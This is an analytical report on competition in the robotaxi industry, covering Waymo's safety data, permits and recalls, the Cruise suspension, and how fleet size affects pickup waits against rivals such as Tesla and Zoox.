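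Mobileye's schedule has slipped. It had expected to remove the safety driver in the United States in 2026, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. By April 2026, Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA was testing about ten vans in Los Angeles and planned to go driverless there in 2027, with more than 500 vehicles by the third quarter (The Next Web, 2026). The same system is meant for Oslo, Hamburg and Berlin, so if it works in one city, several operators could get it at about the same time.

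InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) reports that Mobileye, after years of working through partners, announced in June 2026 that it would also launch its own robotaxi business in 2027. Mobileye's *Driverless MaaS* describes scaling up as the real challenge that remains. Selling the technology may not have been enough to get it onto the road quickly, though Mobileye may simply want a larger share of the revenue.

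WeRide's service in Abu Dhabi, where passengers order its cars through Uber, is probably the closest thing to a supplied system operating without a driver. But WeRide developed its technology by running its own fleets for years, so it is more like Waymo than a parts supplier. If suppliers keep to their schedules, in 2027 carmakers will be able to buy roughly what Waymo first offered the public in 2020.

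### What is still hard to copy

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready for the road (Waymo, 2026). A rival can copy the criteria but has to produce its own results, because a test of Waymo's software on Waymo's car doesn't show how a different car will behave. A carmaker that buys Mobileye's or Wayve's system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its vehicle may brake differently or carry the sensors in different places, so tests on another model don't fully apply.

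Remote assistance is hard to run well. While a Waymo car waits for an answer from a remote assistant, it keeps watching the scene and may decide differently if something changes. According to *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo driver*, the cars resolve the vast majority of such situations on their own.

The number of requests for help determines how many people the company needs. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars needed one minute of help every hour, Waymo would need at least 75 people answering requests at any moment. If each car needed that minute only once every ten hours, eight people would be enough. A follower with less capable software can offer the same rides, but it needs more staff.

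Remote staff also create a new security risk. Waymo employs some of them in the Philippines, and Senator Ed Markey warned that hostile actors could take over an overseas center and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). This is less likely with Waymo's design because its staff advise the car rather than steer it, but any company that adds remote control has to secure it against intruders.

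A lot of Waymo's know-how is in routines that connect the software to the people who run the fleet. In its freeway recall, for example, Waymo updated the software, changed its operations to find planned construction zones in advance, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. A competitor can read the recall notice, but it still has to gather construction schedules and train its own staff.

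This is the kind of knowledge that Mansfield found hardest for imitators to get, but Waymo isn't the only company that has some of it. Uber manages Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, and the fleet company Moove has done the same in Phoenix. Uber also owns and operates the Wayve cars in London. Uber is learning to run robotaxis partly by managing Waymo's fleet, much as Picea learned to make robot vacuums partly by filling iRobot's orders. Uber can use that experience with any supplier whose software becomes good enough.

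## Do a safety record and permits protect the leader?

Waymo's safety record and permits protect it best in California, where no rival can yet sell driverless rides. They protect it much less in Texas and Florida, where Tesla could start with little delay. Showing that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, but showing the same for injuries takes only a few million, which Tesla may already have driven. California also ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in November 2026 despite the company's safety record.

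### Why proof of safety takes so long

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive for a long time without one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American average for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

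Suppose the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. The clean record becomes convincing once a fleet that bad would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. At its recent pace of 6 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover it in 46 weeks. Tesla averaged at most 700,000 driverless miles a week this fall and would need seven and a half years at that pace, though its fleet is growing.

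One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Waymo does not appear to have caused either crash, but the calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo probably hasn't driven far enough yet to meet the requirement.

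Injuries and minor crashes happen far more often than deaths, so a company can measure their rates sooner. The table shows Kalra and Paddock's results for three levels of proof, all with 95 percent confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
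| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. After about 8 million miles, a company whose cars really had 80 percent fewer injuries than human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of showing that they were safer. Waymo published its first detailed comparison in 2023, at 7.1 million miles. Tesla has now driven up to 10 million, so Waymo's head start in gathering evidence on injuries is about three years, though its head start on deaths is much longer.

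### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's latest analysis compares 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with human driving in the same places. It includes crashes that companies must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for passenger cars on surface streets, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury count because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported.

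Waymo had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent fewer than the expected 58. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but chance alone can't explain such a gap. Even if Waymo's true rate were three times as high, it would still be far below the human one.

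Peer-reviewed results lag behind these figures. The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles. In it, Waymo compared 11 types of crash and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety features, Waymo had 86 and 90 percent fewer, respectively, so newer cars do not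 explain most of its advantage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did a more independent study. Its researchers read companies' crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

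| City | Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes compared with human drivers, per Waymo | Reportable crashes compared with human drivers, 2021–2024, per IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% lower | 4% higher (small sample) |
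| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% lower | Not available |
| All | 271.3 million | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The two studies agree that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers overall, but they differ widely on San Francisco, partly because the IIHS study includes crashes without injuries and covers earlier years. The choice of human benchmark also matters. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, so a similar Waymo crash rate looks much better in San Francisco.

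Waymo's injury figures also look better because its cars are often empty. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but about half of driverless crashes happen with nobody on board. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28 percent of driverless ones injured someone, against 66 percent of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent.

Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars had no rider for 48 percent of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026. If that share held everywhere and Waymo counted only miles with a passenger, its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 66 percent. This rough adjustment suggests that Waymo's advantage is real but somewhat smaller than reported.

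The benchmark leaves out freeways, so Waymo's figures are weak evidence of how safe its cars are there. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be.

### What is known about the rivals

No other company has published enough data to support a similar comparison. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). But only Waymo's mileage was available, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the others, and the counts alone don't show how safe their cars were.

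Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the kinds of crashes instead of their frequency. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one hits and the other gets hit, so the ratio is one to one. Automated cars without a driver on board hit the car ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit them from behind. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 14 per 100, but the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45. This is weak but encouraging evidence for other companies' software, though it doesn't show how often their cars crash.

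There is also less driverless data from Waymo's rivals than the federal files suggest. Of the 456 crashes in Jang's 2021 to 2024 sample that involved cars with no driver of any kind, 455 were Waymo's. Another 120 crashes involved cars that companies described as having a remote operator, but a person may have been steering some of those. The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Physical contact data showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the AI model Jang used to read the descriptions identified only seven of them.

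Tesla publishes crash comparisons for its supervised driver assistance, but these are weak evidence about driverless cars because the owner can step in to prevent a crash. It reports its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but in the first months of the service it asked the agency to keep the crash descriptions confidential. In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its robotaxis averaged one airbag deployment about every 10 million kilometers. Without a matching figure for human drivers on the same streets, there is no way to tell from that number whether the cars are safer than people.

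A follower could remove much of Waymo's advantage by publishing its miles and crashes, which would be easy for a company with good results. Tesla and Zoox may have too few miles to want the comparison yet, or they may not like the result.

### Which permits slow followers down?

California has the most demanding rules in the United States. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. A fleet of 20 cars could drive that far in a few weeks, but preparing the evidence and getting through the reviews takes longer.

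California's permit stages have helped Waymo more than any other rule has. More than half of Waymo's cars are in the state, where Zoox still cannot charge for rides and Tesla keeps a person in every car. Tesla's delay is partly its own choice, because as of early 2026 it held only the first DMV permit and had not applied for the next.

Followers in California benefit somewhat from the pioneers' work. Waymo and Cruise spent years answering questions about round-the-clock service, fire trucks and stalled cars, and in August 2023 the Commission allowed both to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. Zoox can now follow the same steps and knows what officials will ask, but it still has to supply its own evidence.

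Texas and Florida are much easier to enter. A 2017 Texas law stopped cities from making their own rules and allowed cars without drivers as long as they were insured, recorded data and could obey traffic law. Texas added a state authorization in 2025, but it relies mostly on the company's own statement that its cars qualify. Florida has required insurance and little else since 2019. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in these two states, which Kothari links to the lighter rules. Light rules also helped Waymo in Arizona, where it started, so they help any company that is ready to launch.

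Federal rules matter mainly for unusual vehicles. American safety standards are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so a company that leaves them out may need an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A Waymo car or an ordinary Tesla Model Y has both and needs no exemption for them. General Motors requested an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a vehicle it had designed for Cruise, and was still waiting when it dropped the vehicle in 2024. NHTSA promised a faster process in 2025, and Zoox, which had applied after General Motors, got its exemption the next year.

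In China, city permits can delay a follower in one place but let it get ahead in another. Cities grant these permits in stages, typically moving the safety employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and then out of the car. Beijing gave its first permits for commercial service to Baidu and Pony.ai on the same day in November 2021, so neither got a head start there. By 2025 Pony.ai said it was the only company with permits for commercial driverless service in all four of the country's largest cities, although Baidu had provided more rides overall.

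### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise was Waymo's strongest American competitor until the fall of 2023. It had trouble with regulators even before its most serious crash. In August 2023, a week after the Commission approved round-the-clock service, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

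Cruise employees met with state and federal officials the next day. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

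On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing because its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators.

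Cruise paid small penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. Losing permission to operate hurt it far more. Cruise did not resume even supervised automated driving until May 2024, in the Phoenix area. The next month, Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

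The crash alone did not necessarily cause Cruise to fail. Cruise had lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, and General Motors said it was leaving the business because expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. But the suspension took away the revenue and driverless miles that might have justified more spending. Cruise could correct the software error within weeks, but the concealment probably did more damage because the company could not regain officials' trust in its reports.

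### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's early recalls mostly involved collisions. Two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed, which led to a recall in February 2024. A collision with a utility pole led to another that June, and crashes into gates and chains led to a third in May 2025. More recent recalls concern cars that went where they shouldn't have or failed to follow instructions, for example by driving into flooded streets or past stopped school buses.

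Some of the fixes didn't work. Waymo finished its recall update for school buses on November 17, 2025. A year later, Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that federal regulators had opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

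Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones have followed the same pattern. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after several cars drove into active work zones, so that it could add what it called "recent technical learnings" to its software, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It also paused all service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston because of flooding and severe weather, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Waymo issued the June recall after cars drove past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It returned to the freeways at the end of July.

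The problem came back in the fall. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

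On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and that the DMV cited the failure of the measures Waymo took after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still tests on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

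None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in Waymo's crash comparisons. Waymo's collision record in California was improving. Hubbard counts 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, including even the slightest contact, down from 291 in the second, even though Waymo's cars drove more. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

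A good crash record can't show whether a car will eventually hit a road worker. Construction crews are a small part of traffic, and a car that enters a work zone ten times without hitting anyone may just have been lucky. The DMV therefore had reason to act before anyone was injured, regardless of Waymo's average crash rate.

Waymo still fared much better than Cruise. It lost its freeway service but kept its permits and continued to operate on city streets. Its safety record may have helped, but so did the absence of injuries, and nobody has accused Waymo of hiding what its cars did. These differences make it impossible to tell how much leniency Waymo earned through its years of safe driving.

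### Does an accident hurt one company or all of them?

If people trust Waymo in particular, its safety record helps it keep the support of customers and officials even when a rival's car hurts someone. But if they judge driverless cars as a group, Waymo loses support when its rivals make mistakes, and its rivals benefit from the confidence Waymo has built. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash to a crash could stop the entire industry.

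The first major test came in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Arizona suspended only Uber's testing, though Toyota also paused its own on public roads. Public opinion turned against driverless cars in general, and in surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers afraid to ride in one rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018. Waymo still started its commercial service in the same area before the end of 2018, with staff in the cars.

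The Cruise crash had no such visible effect. AAA found that 68 percent of drivers were afraid of driverless cars in early 2023, before the crash, 66 percent in early 2024, and 61 percent in 2025. The surveys were national and most respondents had never seen a robotaxi, so opinion in San Francisco may have moved differently. Still, Waymo kept its permits after its main competitor there was gone, and five months after the crash the Public Utilities Commission let it expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

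Passengers have also been forgiving of Waymo's own problems, since its California ridership recovered after the first freeway pause. Some of the summer decline may have come from people avoiding slower trips rather than from a loss of trust.

Local voters and officials are less forgiving, and the whole industry shares the risk. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, residents protested, and city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged the state to let communities vote on whether to allow autonomous cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. A vote against them would shut out Tesla and Zoox along with Waymo. Ballot measures and city bans usually apply to every driverless car, whereas a permit office can punish one company, as California did with Cruise.

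Regulators can also extend a demand made of one company to its rivals. If California makes Waymo prove that its cars recognize construction zones, it will probably ask the same of Tesla. That would slow Tesla down, but Tesla could prepare by reading about the problem in Waymo's recall notices instead of discovering it on the road, as Waymo had to.

Waymo is also the company most exposed to a backlash, because it drives the most. Suppose its cars have 80 percent fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, while Tesla's are only as safe as human drivers. At their recent mileage, Waymo would still have a fatal crash about every year and a half, and Tesla about every two and a half years. The news would report more deaths involving Waymo, even though a mile in a Tesla would be five times as likely to involve a fatal crash.

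## Does each city settle on one robotaxi service?

Most large cities probably have room for more than one robotaxi service. The company with the most cars can usually reach a passenger soonest, but each extra car shortens the wait by less than the one before it. A rival can also match the leader's waits by serving a smaller area. In Austin, where permits are easy to get, Tesla went from about 50 cars in spring 2026 to more than 300 by October, roughly as many as Waymo had there. A large fleet has a more lasting advantage in cost, because it can keep waits short with a smaller share of its cars idle.

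### Why more cars mean shorter waits

When someone orders a ride, the company normally sends the nearest idle car. Suppose idle cars are at random places in a city, with an average of d cars per square kilometer. A circle of radius r around the passenger has an area of πr², and the chance that it contains no idle car is e^(−πdr²). Adding up this chance over all distances gives the average straight-line distance to the nearest car:

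average distance = 1 / (2√d)

Because of the square root, a company needs four times as many idle cars to halve the distance.

Waymo serves roughly 860 square kilometers (about 330 square miles) around San Francisco, according to Herger's figures. If a fleet of 1,200 cars covered that area and 30 percent were idle, there would be 360 idle cars, or 0.42 per square kilometer. The nearest one would be 0.77 kilometers from a passenger on average and, at 20 kilometers per hour, would arrive in 2.3 minutes.

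| Fleet | Idle cars | Average distance to the nearest | Pickup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 2.68 km | 8.0 minutes |
| 400 | 120 | 1.34 km | 4.0 minutes |
| 1,200 | 360 | 0.77 km | 2.3 minutes |
| 4,800 | 1,440 | 0.39 km | 1.2 minutes |

Expanding a fleet from 100 cars to 400 cuts passengers' wait by four minutes. Adding another 800 cuts it by 1.7 minutes, and 3,600 more cut it by only a little over one minute. A leader needs those extra cars to carry more people, but few passengers would choose its service just because a car comes a minute sooner.

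A larger fleet also spends less per ride on idle cars. By the formula, a four-minute pickup requires about 120 idle cars across this area, however many rides the company sells. Those cars make up 10 percent of a fleet of 1,200 but 60 percent of a fleet of 200. The smaller company can offer the same wait, but it has to pay for the idle cars out of far fewer fares until its ridership catches up.

A rival can avoid much of this cost by starting in one part of the city. A hundred cars serving a twelfth of the area, or about 28 square miles, match the 2.3-minute pickup time of 1,200 cars serving the whole area. But the rival then loses every trip that starts or ends outside its zone. If half of all trips started in the zone and half ended there, and where a trip started had no bearing on where it ended, only a quarter of trips would stay inside the zone. Real trips are shorter and more clustered,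 so a well-chosen zone would contain a larger share of them.

### What the formula leaves out

Cars have to follow streets, so on a regular grid the nearest car is about 25 percent farther away by road than in a straight line. Rivers, freeways and one-way streets add to the distance. The car also needs somewhere legal to stop.

Peaks in demand matter more. If a peak cuts the idle share from 30 percent to 5 percent, every pickup time in the table becomes about 2.4 times as long. Passengers would wait 5.7 minutes for a car from the 1,200-car fleet, which most people would accept, but almost 20 minutes for one from the 100-car fleet. The smaller fleet would have only five idle cars, so a few requests at once could use them all.

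Cars also don't spread out evenly. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (Ghili and Kumar, 2021) examines Uber, Lyft and a smaller service, Via, in New York between July 2017 and December 2019. In its model, drivers prefer busy areas because pickups there are quick. Each driver who leaves a quiet neighborhood makes pickups there slower, which gives the remaining drivers another reason to leave.

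This is hard to test because nobody records the people who give up on getting a ride. To get around this, Ghili and Kumar assumed that most people who ride into a neighborhood soon ride out again. If a company brings many people in but takes few out, its cars there are probably scarce or expensive. They found this pattern in the quieter parts of New York, and it was stronger for the smaller companies.

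They estimated that a company needed between 3.29 and 3.64 million rides a month in New York to avoid neglecting the outer areas, which Lyft reached around mid-2018. That is more than twice the number of rides Waymo provided in all of California in its record month. New York is unusually large, so the threshold should be lower elsewhere, but it still matters because a company below it has poor coverage outside the center, while two companies above it can compete on fairly equal terms.

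According to Ghili and Kumar, an early version of Rosaia's New York study found that density was not a significant factor once Uber and Lyft were both large. The later estimate that separate networks wasted 15 percent of driver hours is compatible with this, because a split market can waste both companies' driver time without giving either much advantage over the other.

A robotaxi company can correct some of the imbalance because it decides where its cars wait. But long pickups cost it money too, so it would still keep fewer cars in quiet areas than demand alone would justify. Some cities may therefore end up with two or three services downtown and only one in the outer suburbs.

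### How long do passengers actually wait?

In Austin, the formula fits Waymo's waits fairly well and Tesla's poorly. In spring 2026, Waymo passengers there typically waited three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 at peak times, according to Austin American-Statesman figures cited in Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). Waymo had more than 250 cars in the city. With the same assumptions as before, the formula gives an average pickup time of 3.4 minutes for that many cars spread over the 150 square miles Waymo served in September. It matches the peak waits only if the idle share falls to roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent, though slower traffic probably explains part of the increase.

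For Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), a reporter checked Tesla's app eight times a day for three weeks in April, when the company had about 50 cars in Austin. The wait exceeded 15 minutes on about half of the checks and was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter. No car was available on 27 percent of the checks.

Tesla's Austin service area covered about 272 square miles earlier in the year, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Fifty cars across that area should have reached passengers in about 10 minutes on average. The longer waits suggest that far fewer than 30 percent of Tesla's cars were free, which is what one would expect if the fleet were too small for demand.

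Tesla's service was worse in its newer cities. A Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours to complete a five-mile trip, including 36 minutes of searching for a car, while Uber was offering a car in eight minutes. In Houston, another reporter got one ride, but the app canceled the second.

San Francisco had a similar gap in late 2025, when Tesla had about 156 cars in the area, all with safety monitors, and Waymo had roughly 1,000. If the two fleets had covered the same area with the same share of idle cars, Tesla's riders would have waited about two and a half times as long as Waymo's. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing services, examined nearly 95,000 rides and found longer waits for Tesla. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) attributes the longer waits to Tesla's smaller fleet.

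Waymo riders have also had long waits where its fleet was small. In April 2025, a reporter for Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025) waited as long as 21 minutes in Los Angeles. A year later, Waymo's Los Angeles service was the most reliable in several of the weekly comparisons listed with Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* (2026). It is also one of Waymo's densest networks, with about 7.5 cars per square mile by Herger's figures, twice as many as in San Francisco.

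### The cost of keeping cars nearby

A fleet that keeps cars close to passengers drives many miles empty. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California had no rider for 47.9 percent of their miles, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. Hubbard reports that miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in those three months. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier climbed from 45 percent to around 58 percent as the service matured, and the increase in empty miles reversed about half of that gain.

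Waymo's totals work out to about 2.8 empty miles per ride in the second quarter and 3.9 in the third, when the average ride was 4.25 miles long. In the example with 1,200 cars, the nearest car is about half a mile away, so driving to the pickup would account for only about an eighth of the third quarter's empty miles. Most of the rest must come from cars cruising between rides, moving to other neighborhoods, going to depots, or driving where Waymo doesn't yet carry passengers.

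Hubbard suggests three possible causes, and the data can't separate them:

- Waymo kept adding cars during a weak July and August, so the fleet may have grown faster than demand.
- Waymo is preparing to serve new territory, and its cars may be driving there without passengers.
- Waymo had just returned to the freeways, and its cars may have been poorly positioned while access was only partly back.

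The second would be an investment in growth and the third a temporary problem. The first would be more worrying, because Waymo would already be adding cars in its best markets faster than it can fill them. Ridership recovered strongly in September, which makes a lasting shortage of passengers less likely, but the quarterly figures don't show whether the empty share fell that month. California's freeway ban in November will also make the next quarter's figures hard to interpret.

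Empty miles also require staff. Waymo's remote assistants helped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. They helped 4.9 times per thousand miles in both quarters, so an empty car seems to need about as much help per mile as one carrying passengers.

Uber leaves most of this cost to its drivers, who pay for their own fuel while they wait for rides, whereas Waymo pays for every empty mile itself. If some of those empty miles keep riders' waits short, a smaller rival will have to drive an even larger share of its miles empty to match Waymo's wait times.

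### Depots, chargers and airports

Robotaxis need places to charge, park and get cleaned, and a distant depot adds to their empty miles. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day. A car that goes twice a day to a depot five miles away drives 20 of those miles, more than a tenth, getting there and back. The best sites are therefore close to the busiest neighborhoods, where land is expensive and neighbors may object. In late 2025, Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop using two charging lots overnight after residents complained about noise, and the dispute went to court.

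Getting an electrical connection can delay a new depot as much as getting land does. If a car uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours per mile, 300 cars driving 190 miles a day need about 23 megawatt-hours. Charging them all in eight hours at night would require a connection of about three megawatts, which a utility may need a year or more to install. A company that already has its connections can put new cars into service sooner than one still waiting for a utility to install them.

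But a fleet of that size needs only a few sites, and a large city has many warehouses and parking lots. Tesla already has service centers and fast chargers in every city where it competes with Waymo, although a person or a machine still has to plug the cars in. Early depots probably delay later entrants more than they keep them out, which fits Lieberman's view that taking scarce assets first seldom gives a large advantage.

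Airport access is easier to restrict, because an airport's operator decides which companies may pick up passengers and where. Airport trips are valuable because they are long and in steady demand. Waymo has served Phoenix's airport since 2022 and also takes riders to San Francisco International, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Vs Waymo*. Hubbard thinks airport trips may be one reason Waymo's average ride in California grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles in the third quarter.

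Still, airports usually license several ride-hailing companies, so Waymo's early permits give it a head start but not an exclusive right. Curb space in crowded districts is scarce for everyone. Axios reported that Waymo received $65,000 in parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, and that passengers sometimes had to walk around the corner to meet a car.

Waymo has also had exclusive access to Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta, where people order its cars only through Uber and Uber can't offer other companies' robotaxis. Waymo has told Uber that it will open its own app in both cities in January 2028, which will free Uber to add Waymo's competitors, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). Waymo's existing fleet will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

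Waymo gives up the right to keep rivals off Uber when it opens its own app, but it can then deal with its passengers directly and control where its cars go. In May 2026, dozens of empty Waymos circled a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing.

### Do riders stay with one app?

So far, people who start using Waymo mostly keep using Uber as well. YipitData followed 268 Uber customers who tried Waymo's app. Afterward, in the first half of 2026, they took an average of 25.3 ride-hailing trips, about 16 of them with Uber. Most seem to have kept both apps even though they had more chances than most people to get used to using only one. Before they tried Waymo, they had taken 72 percent more Uber trips than other customers.

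In June 2026, Waymo introduced Waymo Premier, a subscription that gives people a reason to choose Waymo first. It costs $29.99 a month and is open by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026). Members get priority when the app assigns cars, up to five free cancellations, and 10 percent of each fare back as credit.

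The credit alone will rarely pay for the subscription. To earn back the fee, a member has to spend $300 a month, or about 15 rides at the average Waymo fare Obi found in San Francisco. Riders in YipitData's sample took about four rides a month across all services. For most people, then, the fee mainly buys priority, which is worth the most at busy times, when few cars are idle. Waymo can shorten members' waits at those times only by making other passengers wait longer, so priority would lose its value if everyone subscribed.

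Premier works much like Amazon Prime, but the discount is too small to keep members if a rival's fares are much lower. Tesla or Uber could also offer a similar plan, and Uber already sells a membership.

Most surveys cover driverless cars in general, so they reveal little about loyalty to Waymo. In Obi's 2025 survey of more than 500 riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, many preferred a driverless car to one with a driver. Waymo was then the only company they could get one from, so the result doesn't show whether they would have chosen Waymo over Tesla.

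Obi (2026) found that 63 percent of people in states with a robotaxi service were comfortable with driverless cars, up from 35 percent the previous spring. Nearly half thought these cars could become their main way of taking a ride, up from 24 percent. Nationally, only about 23 percent of adults in a Pew survey cited by The Texas Tribune (2026) said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one.

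If people grow more comfortable with driverless cars after seeing Waymo's on the street, every company with a driverless car benefits, including Tesla and Zoox, even though Waymo has paid for most of that familiarity.

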